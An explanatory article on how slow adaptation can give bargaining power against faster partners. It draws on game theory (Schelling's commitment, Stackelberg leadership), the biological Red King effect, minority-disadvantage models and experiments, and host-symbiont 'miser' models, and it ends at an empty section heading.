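# Slow adaptation as bargaining power against partners who adjust quickly

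## Why being unable to move can be an advantage

The idea that slow adaptation can be a source of bargaining power comes from game theory and evolutionary biology. It concerns two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and keep adjusting their strategies, one rarely or in small steps and the other often or in large steps. In some dealings, the idea goes, the slow side ends up with the larger share because the fast side adjusts to whatever the slow side is doing. This can happen even though the fast side can take up any opening sooner.

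*The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) argues that when two species benefit each other, slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", which allows it to commit to threats and so to bargain better. The image of tied hands comes from an older argument about human bargaining, and an economic model of the 1930s has much the same logic. But both deal with a party that cannot move at all. A slow party can move, so it is far from obvious that their conclusions apply to it.

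### Best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. A player's best response is the strategy that pays it most, given what the other is doing now. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, says the basic reason to care about equilibria is that if everyone expected a pair that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it.

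A small division game shows how this works. Two parties have 10 to split, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. In the table, the first number in each cell goes to the party choosing the row and the second to its partner.

| | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
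| Demand 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best response to a demand of 4 is 6, the best response to 5 is 5, and the best response to 6 is 4. So the pairs (6, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 6) are all Nash equilibria. Each party prefers the one in which it gets 6, but the reasoning that rules out other pairs gives no basis for choosing among these three or predicting which will occur. Myerson stresses that this problem is common.

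Now suppose that one party can only demand 6. Its partner gets 4 by asking for 4, and nothing by asking for more. The partner's best response is to accept the smaller share, so it is now clear which equilibrium will come about.

### The firm that moves first

The same thing can happen when the choices are a matter of degree. Suppose two firms with no costs sell an identical product. They choose quantities q1 and q2, and the market price is 12 − q1 − q2. The first firm's profit, q1(12 − q1 − q2), is highest when q1 = (12 − q2)/2. This is its best response, and the other firm's has the same form. The two best responses meet where each firm produces 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. This is the Nash equilibrium, which economists usually name after Augustin Cournot, who studied such markets in 1838.

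The variant with a first mover comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the English translation of a book he published in German in 1934. One firm, now known as the Stackelberg leader, fixes its quantity q1 first, expecting the follower to choose its best response, and the follower does. Since the leader knows that the follower will produce (12 − q1)/2, it can write its own profit as q1(12 − q1)/2, which is highest at q1 = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7.

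The leader's best response to the follower's 3 is 4.5, not 6, so if the leader could revise its quantity after the follower had settled, it would cut back and earn 20.25. A follower who knew this would have no reason to settle at 3. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, concludes that the Nash-Cournot outcome emerges once the game becomes dynamic. To lead, a firm therefore needs something that holds it at 6. The two firms cannot both lead, because if each produces 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

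The division game doesn't have this problem, because a party that demands 6 from a partner who asks for 4 is already giving its best response and has no reason to change.

### Tied hands

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), examines what could hold a party in place when people bargain, and why the party would want to be held. Schelling started from the difficulty that the division game illustrates. Both sides prefer any deal within some range to no agreement, so at any point in that range at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it. His answer was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

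His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so his claim is now true. The seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house, and if $16,000 is better for the seller than no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

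This is commitment in the sense used here, which means that a party cannot or will not change its strategy after seeing the other's reply, and the other must take this into account. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Later in the book, Schelling defines commitment more exactly as subtracting a penalty from one's own payoffs for every strategy except the chosen one. In the division game, a party could arrange to forfeit 6 whenever it demands 4 or 5. Demanding 4 would then leave it with −2, and demanding 5 with −1 at best, while demanding 6 would yield either 6 or nothing. It will therefore demand 6 whatever its partner does, and the partner's best response is 4. The party gets the largest share on offer, even though it has only lowered its own payoffs, in six of the table's nine cells.

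Schelling notes that if the payoffs had been like this from the start, the party would have won without making any move, so commitment doesn't have to be clever or even intended. He remarks that a skilled negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. It is therefore at least possible for a species, which has no tactics, to be in the same position as the buyer with the bet.

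Schelling also saw several ways the tactic could fail. The seller must know about the bet and understand it; otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. An angry seller might keep the house out of spite. The seller might also pay the third party to release the buyer. And the seller may have made a bet too. If the two bargain by letter, and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives, they can lock themselves into incompatible positions and lose the sale. The advantage comes from being the only one who is committed. In theory, a proposer who alone can commit takes almost everything, whereas two parties who commit simultaneously get equal shares. *Evolution in Imperfect Commitment Bargaining* studies what lies between these two extremes.

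The second player remains free to choose after the first has committed. Schelling insists that a commitment works only because the second player, seeing the options that remain, chooses in the first player's favour, whereas the faster runner in a race wins automatically.

### From commitment to slowness

In Schelling's bargaining, the second player foresees what the first will do, but two parties that adapt may foresee nothing. They try strategies and change them in response to the payoffs they receive. Each party has its own adaptation rate, which is how far or how often it makes these changes. For slowness to have the same effect as a commitment, four things have to happen, and any of them can fail.

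1. The slow side stays put while the fast side adjusts. This takes a large enough gap between the two adaptation rates. If the slow side is only somewhat slower, it may start giving ground before its partner has finished responding.

2. The fast side notices and gives a best response. It need not understand why its partner is not moving. In the division game it only has to try a demand of 4 against a demand of 6 and find that 4 is more than nothing. But it may never try, or its payoffs may be too noisy to learn from, or it may be a person who would rather have nothing than the smaller share.

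3. The reply favours the slow side. It does so in both examples, where the best answer to a large demand or a large output is a small one. It does not in a game of pure conflict. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever cannot change sides of the coin loses every round to an opponent who can. Schelling himself points to this contrast: in pure conflict one tries to keep one's strategy from being found out, while a committed bargainer wants the other side to take it for granted.

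4. The slow side ends at a strategy that exploits all this. Being hard to move protects a bad position as well as a good one. A party stuck at a demand of 4 meets a demand of 6. A firm stuck at an output of 2 meets a reply of 5, and earns 10 to its rival's 25.

That last requirement is easy to overlook, because von Stackelberg's leader calculates that 6 is the right quantity. A firm that adjusts by trial and error might never get there. Suppose both firms are at 4 and the slow one tries 5. As long as its rival stays at 4, its profit drops from 16 to 15, which gives it a reason to go back. Its profit rises to 17.5 only if it stays at 5 until the rival has cut output to 3.5.

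### Late is not the same as never

Unlike a committed party, a slow party eventually moves, but the difference doesn't matter if the bargaining ends first. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The board might well change its mind, but by then the sale will be over. Even a commitment that expires before the bargaining ends can be useful. Massey (2014), in a thesis on bargaining over several periods, found that when commitments last only a limited time, a rational player can still gain considerably by imitating a committed one, although the results differ in important ways from those for unlimited commitment.

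The two example games differ when play continues indefinitely. In the division game, if both parties start by demanding 6, they get nothing, and each would gain by dropping to 4. The fast side drops first. The slow side isn't committed to 6 and would also have dropped if its partner had waited. But its slowness only has to last until the fast side moves, because demanding 6 is then its best response.

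In the quantity game, the slow firm has an incentive to give up its lead. Suppose it starts at an output of 6. Each round, the fast firm gives its best response, and the slow firm then moves a tenth of the way towards its own best response. When the slow firm produces s, the fast firm produces 6 − s/2, and the slow firm's best response to that is 3 + s/4. The gap between the slow firm's output and its best response is three quarters of its distance from the equilibrium output of 4, so closing a tenth of the gap shrinks its lead over equilibrium by 7.5 per cent a round. The lead halves in about nine rounds, or about 92 if the firm moves only a hundredth of the way each time. Adjusting more slowly lets the firm earn more than 16 for longer, possibly much longer, but as long as it keeps adjusting, both firms end up producing 4, however small the steps are.

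Slowness and commitment also differ when the fast side can look ahead. So far it has responded only to what its partner is doing now. Suppose the fast side in the division game knows that the slow side will lower its demand from 6 to 4 after T rounds of getting nothing, and that the game lasts N rounds. If the fast side gives way at once, it gets 4 in every round, or 4N in total. If it holds out for 6, it gets nothing for T rounds and 6 in each of the rest, or 6(N − T) in total. Holding out gets it more whenever N is greater than 3T. A patient fast side can therefore wait out a slow partner if the game lasts long enough, but it gains nothing by waiting for a committed one.

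## How the slow side can win by where the process starts

A fast side that looks ahead may be able to outwait a slow one, but evolving species do not look ahead. More successful strategies spread through a population, and less successful ones die out. Speed can still affect who gets the larger share, because a game may have several equilibria, and the one that two species reach can depend on how quickly each changes.

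Biologists usually expect faster evolution to be an advantage. *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (University of Washington, 2002) gives the example of a predator, which has to evolve quickly or it will go hungry. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that in her country one must run flat out just to stay put. Bergstrom and Lachmann called the slower species's advantage in mutualisms (relationships that benefit both species) the Red King effect.

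### Two species and two ways to share

Their model gives each species two strategies, which Gokhale and Traulsen (2012) call selfish and generous in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*. The first number in each cell is the payoff to a member of species 1.

| | Species 2 generous | Species 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Species 1 generous | k, k | 1, 2 |

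Each party gets k when both are generous, where k is at least 0 and less than 2. If k = 1, this is a division game in which two parties have 3 to split and each demands 1 or 2. For any such k, there are two equilibria in which each species sticks to one strategy. In both, one species is selfish and the other generous, and each species prefers the equilibrium in which it is selfish.

Members of each species meet random members of the other. Bergstrom and Lachmann assume that the strategies then spread by replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in game theory. Under this rule, a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average payoff. Let x be the selfish share of species 1 and y the selfish share of species 2. A selfish member of species 1 earns 2(1 − y) on average, and a generous one earns k(1 − y) + y. Working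 out the difference, and doing the same for species 2, gives

dx/dt = m x(1 − x)[(2 − k) − (3 − k)y]

dy/dt = n y(1 − y)[(2 − k) − (3 − k)x]

where m and n set the speeds of the two species. The term in square brackets determines the direction of change. Selfishness spreads in one species as long as the selfish share of the other is below (2 − k)/(3 − k), and it declines once the other's share is above that threshold.

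From almost any starting mix, the process ends at one of the two equilibria. The set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. If m and n are equal, the two basins are the same size. Making one species faster shifts the border between the basins but doesn't move the equilibria.

### When one species is much faster

The effect is easiest to see in the extreme case. Suppose species 2 evolves so fast that it settles before species 1 has noticeably changed. Its generous members earn x + k(1 − x), and its selfish members earn 2(1 − x). Generosity therefore pays better if

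x > (2 − k)/(3 − k).

If species 1 starts above this threshold, species 2 becomes entirely generous. Selfish members of species 1 then earn 2 while generous ones earn k, so species 1 gradually becomes entirely selfish and gets the larger share. If species 1 starts below the threshold, species 2 becomes entirely selfish. Species 1 then has to become generous, since generosity earns it 1 and selfishness earns it nothing. The starting mix of species 2 makes no difference, as long as both strategies are present.

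If every starting value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that x starts above the threshold is 1 − (2 − k)/(3 − k) = 1/(3 − k). At k = 1.5, the slow species wins two thirds of the time and earns an average of 1.67, compared with its partner's 1.33. At k = 0.5, it wins only 40 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent it would win if both species evolved at the same speed.

Smaller differences in speed have less effect. In numerical solutions with k = 1.5 and species 2 eight times as fast as species 1, the slow species gets the larger share from about 60 per cent of starting points. Bergstrom and Lachmann also report that population structure magnifies the slow species' advantage.

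Slow adaptation is much weaker than commitment. A species that could only be selfish would get the larger share every time, but a slow species just keeps its starting mix for a while, whatever that mix is. At k = 1.5, a slow species that starts with 20 per cent of its members selfish is sure to get the smaller share if its partner is fast enough, and it might have done better if it had adapted faster.

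### Why the advantage reverses at k = 1

The fast species adapts to a partner population with a random mix of strategies, in which half the members are selfish on average. Selfishness earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. Generosity earns k half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of (k + 1)/2. Generosity is therefore the better reply if k is greater than 1, and selfishness is better if k is less than 1. The fast species adopts the better reply before the slow species has adapted. If that reply is generosity, the slow species can exploit it, but if it is selfishness, the slow species has to accept it.

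Gokhale and Traulsen explain the reversal by dividing the possible starting points into three groups. At k = 1.5 the threshold is one third. In four ninths of starts, one species is above the threshold and the other is below it. Speed doesn't matter in these cases, because the species above the threshold always gets the larger share, and each species is in that position half the time. In another four ninths, both species start above the threshold, so generosity pays better in both. The fast species becomes generous first, which leaves the slow one free to be selfish. The same happens in the division game when both parties start by demanding 6 and the faster one drops to 4. In the last ninth, both species start below the threshold and selfishness pays better in both, so the fast species becomes selfish first and wins. A very slow species therefore wins two ninths plus four ninths of the time,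 which is the two thirds found above.

At k = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.6. Both species then move towards selfishness from 36 per cent of starting points and towards generosity from only 16 per cent, so being fast is an advantage on balance.

The number of partners matters for similar reasons. In Gokhale and Traulsen's version of the game, a single generous participant gives everyone a benefit of 2, and the generous participants split a cost of 1. With two participants, this is the game above with k = 1.5. With twenty, each individual faces nineteen members of the other species, and at least one of them is very likely to be generous, so selfishness is the better reply unless about 94 per cent or more of the other species is selfish. A very fast species will therefore become selfish from almost any start, and the slow one will bear the cost. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between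 the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards or unequal payoffs can also shift the advantage from one side to the other.

All of these probabilities assume that every starting mix is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real species. If both species start out mostly generous, the faster one will usually be the first to take advantage, even at k = 1.5, whereas the slower one is favoured when both start out mostly selfish, even at k = 0.5. Predicting who benefits in an actual mutualism would therefore require knowing something about its history as well as its payoffs.

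### Which kind of speed matters

A species can evolve quickly because it has short generations, frequent mutations, a large population or strong selection, meaning that payoffs strongly affect reproduction. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, separated these factors in a model that includes mutation and chance. Over 50 generations, their results resembled Bergstrom and Lachmann's. At k = 1.5, the population with longer generations, smaller size or weaker selection tended to do better. Selection had the largest effect, and mutation rate had none. Over 50,000 generations, the starting point no longer mattered, because rare mutations had repeatedly moved the populations from one equilibrium to the other. Generation time now had almost no effect, and weak selection and small size had become disadvantages. To leave an equilibrium, a mutation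 that lowers its bearer's payoff must spread by luck, which is easier where selection is weak. At k = 1.5, the most likely way out is for the selfish species to turn generous, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 1.5, so a species under weak selection more often drifts out of the equilibrium it prefers. At k = 0.5, the most likely way out is for the generous species to turn selfish, so weak selection becomes an advantage in the long run. These long-run effects can be large. With 100 individuals in each population and k = 1.5, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent at its preferred equilibrium to time spent at the other by 35 per cent. But if both populations are large and under strong selection, moving between equilibria can take so long that only the short-run results are relevant.

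### Minorities as fast learners

Groups of people can also adapt to each other at different speeds, and Bruner pointed out in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that this can happen simply because one group is smaller. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, a minority member meets majority members about nine times as often as a majority member meets minority members. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with the minority. If minority members first learn that modest demands are safe, they will start making them, and the majority will later learn that it can ask for more. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. It requires no prejudice and no difference in ability or preferences.

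The effect depends on the difference in learning speed. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, notes that it disappears from Bruner's model if people switch to their best response at a rate unrelated to how much they stand to gain, because both groups then adapt equally fast. Other things that slow a group's response, such as a long shared memory of past bargains, can have an effect similar to that of group size.

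O'Connor tested whether the effect holds in a model closer to human learning. Her simulated agents have 10 to divide and can demand a low amount L, an equal share of 5, or the remainder 10 − L. Each agent remembers its last few encounters with each group and makes the demand that would have earned it the most in those encounters. Agents start with no memories and choose their first demands at random. When L was 3, 4 or 4.5, the larger the majority, the more likely it was to end up demanding the high amount from the minority. When L was 1 or 2, the minority had the advantage instead, but this effect was smaller because the two groups usually settled on equal shares.

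The reversal has much the same cause as the one at k = 1. Consider a simplified game without the equal share, in which half of one's partners make the low demand. If the demands are 4 and 6, the low one always earns 4 and the high one earns 3 on average, so a fast learner adopts the low demand. If the demands are 2 and 8, the low one always earns 2 and the high one earns 4 on average, so a fast learner adopts the high demand. In this simplified game, the switch comes at L = 10/3.

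O'Connor argues that the version that hurts minorities is the more likely one in practice. One reason is risk aversion. If people value each additional unit less than the one before, a small but certain amount becomes more attractive, and in her simulations this turned the minority's advantage at L = 2 into a disadvantage. Another reason is suspicion of strangers, which she modelled by giving agents who had never met the other group some probability of opening with the high demand. With a 90 per cent majority and L = 3, raising that probability increased the share of runs in which the majority ended up making the high demand from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent. Minority members quickly learn to give way to aggressive partners, while majority members meet the minority too rarely to learn to do the same in time.

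O'Connor obtained similar results by assuming that a norm favouring the majority already existed when the groups met. This is less surprising, since such a norm starts the process close to the unequal outcome. The majority does not always gain the advantage in models of this general kind. With nine possible demands and no risk aversion, she found a slight advantage for the minority. Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that majorities gain in high-conflict games and minorities in low-conflict ones.

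### An experiment with unequal groups

Mohseni, O’Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, looked for the effect in people. They ran 14 eight-person sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory. In each session, the software assigned six participants to a majority and two to a minority, and for 100 rounds it paired each minority member with a random majority member. Minority members therefore played every round, while majority members played an average of 33. Each pair played the division game, with each player limited to choosing 4 or 6. Participants earned $7 plus their average payoff from five randomly selected rounds. They did not know that there were two groups, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from their experience of play.

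Beforehand, the researchers simulated the same setup with agents who had a limited memory and chose the best response to what they remembered. The majority ended up demanding 6 in 65 per cent of the simulations, so even in theory the researchers expected this outcome to be common but to have many exceptions.

In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 almost equally often. In the last 20, minority members chose it 69 per cent of the time and majority members 50 per cent (p = 0.04). The increase in this gap over the session was also statistically significant (p = 0.027). The minority chose 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and by more than 25 percentage points in seven of them. In one session, the majority chose it more often by more than 25 points. In the clearest case, a laboratory session, the minority members chose 4 in all of the last 20 rounds, while the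 majority chose it 8 per cent of the time.

The average effect is modest. When one person chooses 4 and the other 6, their payoffs differ by 2, so a gap of 19 percentage points is worth about 0.4 per encounter. That is roughly a fifth of what the majority would gain from a fully established convention. Many majority members kept choosing 4 even when the minority had become accommodating, perhaps because they were cautious or disliked taking more than the other person. Some participants kept choosing 6 even when it cost them money.

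Mohseni and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They calculate that a study of this size would have only a 58 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found. They also removed the equal split, which people strongly favour in laboratory bargaining, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain if participants could choose 5.

The result is also hard to interpret because, by the end of a session, minority members had played about three times as many rounds as majority members. If people drift towards the safer choice as they gain experience, the minority would choose 4 more often in the last 20 rounds even if the majority would later do the same. The Red King effect also requires the majority to learn to hold out for 6. Longer sessions, in which majority members played as many rounds as the minority had, would help distinguish these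 explanations.

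## How a slow host comes to lead its fast partners

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, a slow species gets the larger share only if it starts with enough selfish members. Individuals in the model meet random members of the other species and have no partners of their own. In many real symbioses, which are close and lasting relationships between species, a host such as a plant or a coral instead carries its own population of much smaller partners, called symbionts, which may go through many generations in the host's lifetime.

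In *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, Damore and Gore (2011) modeled this arrangement as a game. They found that if symbionts evolve much faster than hosts, both species reach the same outcome as if each host moved first and its symbionts then responded. The host no longer needs a favorable starting point, because selection takes it to the strategy that a Stackelberg leader would choose.

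A slow host comes to lead because it keeps the same strategy for life while its symbionts compete with each other. The symbionts that do best against this host take over. By the time selection acts on the host, most of what it has gained has come from symbionts that had already adapted to it. Hosts whose strategies cause symbionts to adapt in ways that benefit the host therefore leave more offspring.

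In the game with selfish and generous strategies, symbionts in a selfish host earn 1 if they are generous and nothing if they are selfish, so they become generous and the host earns 2. Symbionts in a generous host earn 2 if they are selfish and only k if they are generous, so they become selfish and the host earns 1. Selfish hosts therefore spread, however rare they are at first and whatever the value of k.

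### How selection finds the leader's strategy

The quantity game shows why trial and error now works. When the slow firm raised its output, it lost money until its rival responded. Suppose instead that output is an inherited trait of hosts, and that each host's partners settle on their best response during its lifetime. A host with output s then earns s(12 − s)/2, which is the leader's profit from the first section. A mutant with an output of 5 earns 17.5, while hosts with an output of 4 earn 16, so the mutant spreads. Further small increases raise earnings until output reaches 6.

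Hosts also keep producing 6, even though a leader could gain by cutting its output after its rival had settled. A mutant host that produces 4.5 all its life earns about 16.9 instead of 18, because its partners respond by producing 3.75. It would gain from the cut only if its partners did not respond.

Day and McLeod (2018), in *The Role of Phenotypic Plasticity in Moderating Evolutionary Conflict*, give a general reason why the party that doesn't respond can gain. At an equilibrium, a small change in a party's own trait has almost no direct effect on its payoff, because the trait is already a best response. If the partner responds to the change, however, the party gains or loses by roughly

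(effect of the partner's trait on the party) × (slope of the partner's response) × (size of the change).

If neither of the first two factors is zero, a small change in one direction must be profitable. In the quantity game, raising output from 4 to 4.1 reduces a firm's profit by 0.01 if its rival stays at 4, but increases it by about 0.2 if the rival plays its best response.

A party may gain or lose by being able to respond. Day and McLeod's main example is a parasite whose virulence, the extra risk of death it causes, stays fixed during an infection while the host's immune system adjusts. If the host's best response to greater virulence is to clear the infection more slowly, the parasite evolves to be more virulent and the host ends up worse off than if it could not respond. If the best response is instead to clear the infection faster, the parasite evolves to be less virulent and both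 gain.

When a parasite keeps the same virulence throughout an infection and the host's immune system adjusts to it, the parasite leads, even though parasite populations often evolve faster than their hosts. The leader is the party that doesn't adjust during the relationship. But leading isn't always an advantage in antagonistic relationships. Damore and Gore found that moving first handicaps a slow host in such relationships, just as showing a coin first handicaps a player in matching pennies.

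### The miser

A host may also be able to reward its symbionts according to what they do. Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, analysed this possibility for endosymbionts, which live inside their hosts. In their model, a symbiont helps its host to a degree s, and the host helps the symbiont to a degree h, both between 0 and 1. For each unit of help, the giver loses c and the receiver gains b, where b is greater than c. If b and c are the same for both species, the symbiont's net gain is bh − cs and the host's is bs − ch.

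In this prisoner's dilemma, both do better if both help than if neither does, but each gains by withholding its own help. The host can't get help by committing to a fixed amount h, because a symbiont does best by giving nothing whatever h is. To get anything, the host has to make its help depend on the symbiont's.

Frean and Abraham therefore give the host a rule,

h = H0 + (H1 − H0)s,

where H0 is the help it gives to a symbiont that does nothing and H1 is the help it gives to one that cooperates fully. Putting this into the symbiont's payoff gives

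bH0 + [b(H1 − H0) − c]s.

The symbiont gains more by helping more if the term in square brackets is positive, that is, if the host's responsiveness, H1 − H0, exceeds c/b. Fast-evolving symbionts then move to full cooperation. If responsiveness is below c/b, they stop helping altogether.

A host above the threshold earns b − cH1, and one below it earns −cH0. The best rule is therefore to give nothing to a symbiont that does nothing, and to return just over c/b for full cooperation. Frean and Abraham call a host with this rule a miser. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25, and hosts that give nothing to uncooperative symbionts get these results:

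| Help returned for full cooperation | Symbionts evolve towards | Host earns | Each symbiont earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Full cooperation | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.26 | Full cooperation | 3.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.24 | No cooperation | 0 | 0 |

The top row is tit-for-tat, in which the host returns as much help as it receives. If the host instead returns just over 0.25 of what it receives, its payoff rises from 3 to almost 3.75, and the symbiont's falls from 3 to just above zero. The host gains much less than the symbiont loses, because the help it withholds would have given the symbiont four times what withholding it saves the host. In effect, the miser makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the symbionts evolve as if they accept anything better than nothing.

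The host in this model responds to each symbiont immediately, but its rule for responding changes slowly. This slow change rewards the host for returning less, but also limits how little it can return. If selection acted on hosts before their symbionts had adapted, a host that returned less would always do better, and hosts would evolve to return nothing. Because selection acts after the symbionts have adapted, a host that drops below the threshold loses their help and does worse. Strategies that extort cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can likewise emerge in the slower of two populations.

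Frean and Abraham also let symbionts respond to the host's help, to test whether symbionts lose only because they have no rule of their own. When both sides have such rules, their behaviour settles within about 10 to 20 responses, and the threshold for a symbiont that evolves fast enough is the same as before.

### What happened in the simulation

Frean and Abraham then simulated 100 hosts, each with its own 25 symbionts. Both species followed rules of the kind described above, with random starting values. The program repeatedly picked two symbionts from the same host and replaced the one with the lower payoff by a slightly mutated copy of the other. Hosts competed in the same way but more slowly, with symbionts going through 25 generations for every host replaced. Each new host started with new random symbionts and had to get them to cooperate from scratch.

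With b = 10 and c = 1, misers came to dominate the host population, and most symbionts cooperated almost unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. When a mutation occasionally made a host too stingy, its symbionts stopped cooperating, its payoff fell, and selection removed it. Lowering c didn't make the division fairer, because the threshold c/b falls with it and hosts return even less.

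The result depended on hosts treating symbionts individually. When hosts responded to the average cooperation of their symbionts instead, both species soon stopped cooperating. However responsive such a host is, it gives all its symbionts the same help, so a symbiont that gives less does better and replaces the others. A host can therefore have its own symbionts, evolve far more slowly than they do, and still get nothing from them.

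Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, reach a much less favourable conclusion for hosts. Their model concerns species that cannot live without each other. A host's traits affect all of its symbionts equally and so have no influence on which of them win, much as in Frean and Abraham's failed simulation. Symbionts that take more from the host spread within it. The only opposing force is that hosts with greedy symbionts have fewer offspring. In the basic version of the model, symbionts evolve to help their hosts if

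Nα > β(2Nm + K),

where N is the number of hosts, K is the number of symbionts in each, and m is the chance that a host receives a symbiont from elsewhere in each generation. The strength of selection is α for the benefit that hosts get from helpful symbionts and β for the benefit that symbionts get from being selfish.

If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, m is zero, and a large host population can meet this condition. With α = β and 100 symbionts per host, just over 100 hosts are enough. But if every host receives one outside symbiont per generation, the right-hand side becomes β(2N + 100), and no number of hosts is enough unless α is more than twice β. Faster turnover among symbionts also favours exploitation, because more mutants and migrants arrive during each host's life. Hosts also evolve to take more from their symbionts, and often the resulting stalemate leaves the host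 no better off than at the start. Lynch and colleagues conclude that enslaving a symbiont requires "a narrow mix of population-biological features".

The two models disagree mainly because only Frean and Abraham's lets hosts reward individual symbionts. Evidence on whether real hosts can do this is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that some hosts punish uncooperative partners, but they also note that in legumes and their nitrogen-fixing bacteria, the differences between individuals may be too small to detect. Frean and Abraham suggest that a host might not need to identify cheats. If it needs symbionts to convert one compound into another, it could release something that is toxic only where the first compound is still present, which would poison only the symbionts that had not converted it.

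### Why the follower has to stay with its leader

A host can lead only if the partners that adapt to its strategy also determine its payoff. Suppose all hosts in the quantity game share one pool of partners, which adapt to the average host. If the average output is 4, a host that raises its own to 5 has almost no effect on the pool, so it earns less than the others and selection removes it. If all hosts produced 5, the pool would adapt and each would earn 17.5. But a host that then cut back to 4.25 would earn about 18.1. All hosts benefit from leading together, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

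Ties can also be partial. Let S be the output of most hosts and s that of a mutant, and suppose that the mutant's partners adapt to a mixture of the two, rs + (1 − r)S. The weight r is 1 if they adapt only to their own host, and 0 if they adapt only to the average. The mutant earns

s[6 − s + (rs + (1 − r)S)/2].

Mutants stop gaining an advantage when the usual output reaches 12/(3 − r). That output is 4 (the Nash equilibrium) when r = 0 and 6 (the leader's output) when r = 1. At r = 0.5 it is 4.8, and hosts earn about 17.3, so a loose tie gives them part of the leader's advantage. The output doesn't depend on how slow the hosts are, provided their partners have time to adapt, so making the hosts even slower can't make up for a loose tie.

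The number of partners on each side also matters in Gao and colleagues' model. When many fast-evolving symbionts share one slow host, as wasps share a fig tree, the host tends to get the larger share. When individuals on both sides have many partners, as plants and some root fungi do, the fast symbiont has the advantage. This is only indirect support for the idea that followers must stay with their leader, because individuals in the model meet in random groups and no symbiont is tied to a particular host. The symbionts' advantage probably comes from the effect that Gokhale and Traulsen described, in which having many partners makes selfishness safer. Slowness also doesn't fully explain the host's larger share, because the species with fewer participants gets more even when both evolve at the same speed.

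A symbiont that can leave its host also has bargaining power. Symbionts in Frean and Abraham's model stay in one host until it dies, but Frean and Abraham compare symbionts that are free to leave to employees who can look for another job. With b = 4 and c = 1, suppose a symbiont could earn 1 elsewhere after allowing for the risks of moving. A host would then have to return at least 0.5 to keep it, and would earn 3.5 instead of almost 3.75. Frean and Abraham therefore expect hosts to evolve barriers to leaving. They suggest that legumes may partly be doing this by enclosing bacteria in root nodules, although the enclosure may simply help the plant absorb nitrogen.

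Even captive symbionts might do better than the model predicts. A host that returns little may be able to support fewer symbionts, and so receive less help. Selection on the symbionts also becomes very weak near the threshold, where cooperating is barely better for them than not cooperating, so a host may need to return noticeably more than c/b to keep them cooperating reliably. But hosts that inherit cooperative symbionts, instead of starting with random ones, could probably return less.

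### Who gains in real partnerships

Frean and Abraham wanted to explain why many hosts seem to benefit greatly from symbionts that get little in return. Most nitrogen-fixing bacteria, for example, hardly reproduce inside a legume's root nodules, though they reproduce well in soil. The algae in corals give up most of the sugars they make, lose their cell walls and flagella, and reproduce more slowly.

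These observations don't show that the algae are worse off. *Production possibility frontiers in phototroph:heterotroph symbioses* objects to treating such changes as losses, and to models that group very different symbioses together. An alga that reproduces slowly in a coral might still do better than it would outside, where it could starve or be eaten. Measuring how much it gains would require comparing its survival and reproduction in both places, including how often its descendants leave and find new hosts.

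The case is clearer for *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that needs certain bacteria to survive. *Hostage situation or harmony?*, a University of British Columbia announcement, reports that the bacteria gain no advantage from the relationship. The hosts take them in from the environment, then discard them and pick up fresh ones. This is about as one-sided as Frean and Abraham's model predicts, but it may have another cause. A host that can capture and replace its partners may not need to reward them, and the bacteria may help without having adapted to any particular host.

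### What genomes can reveal

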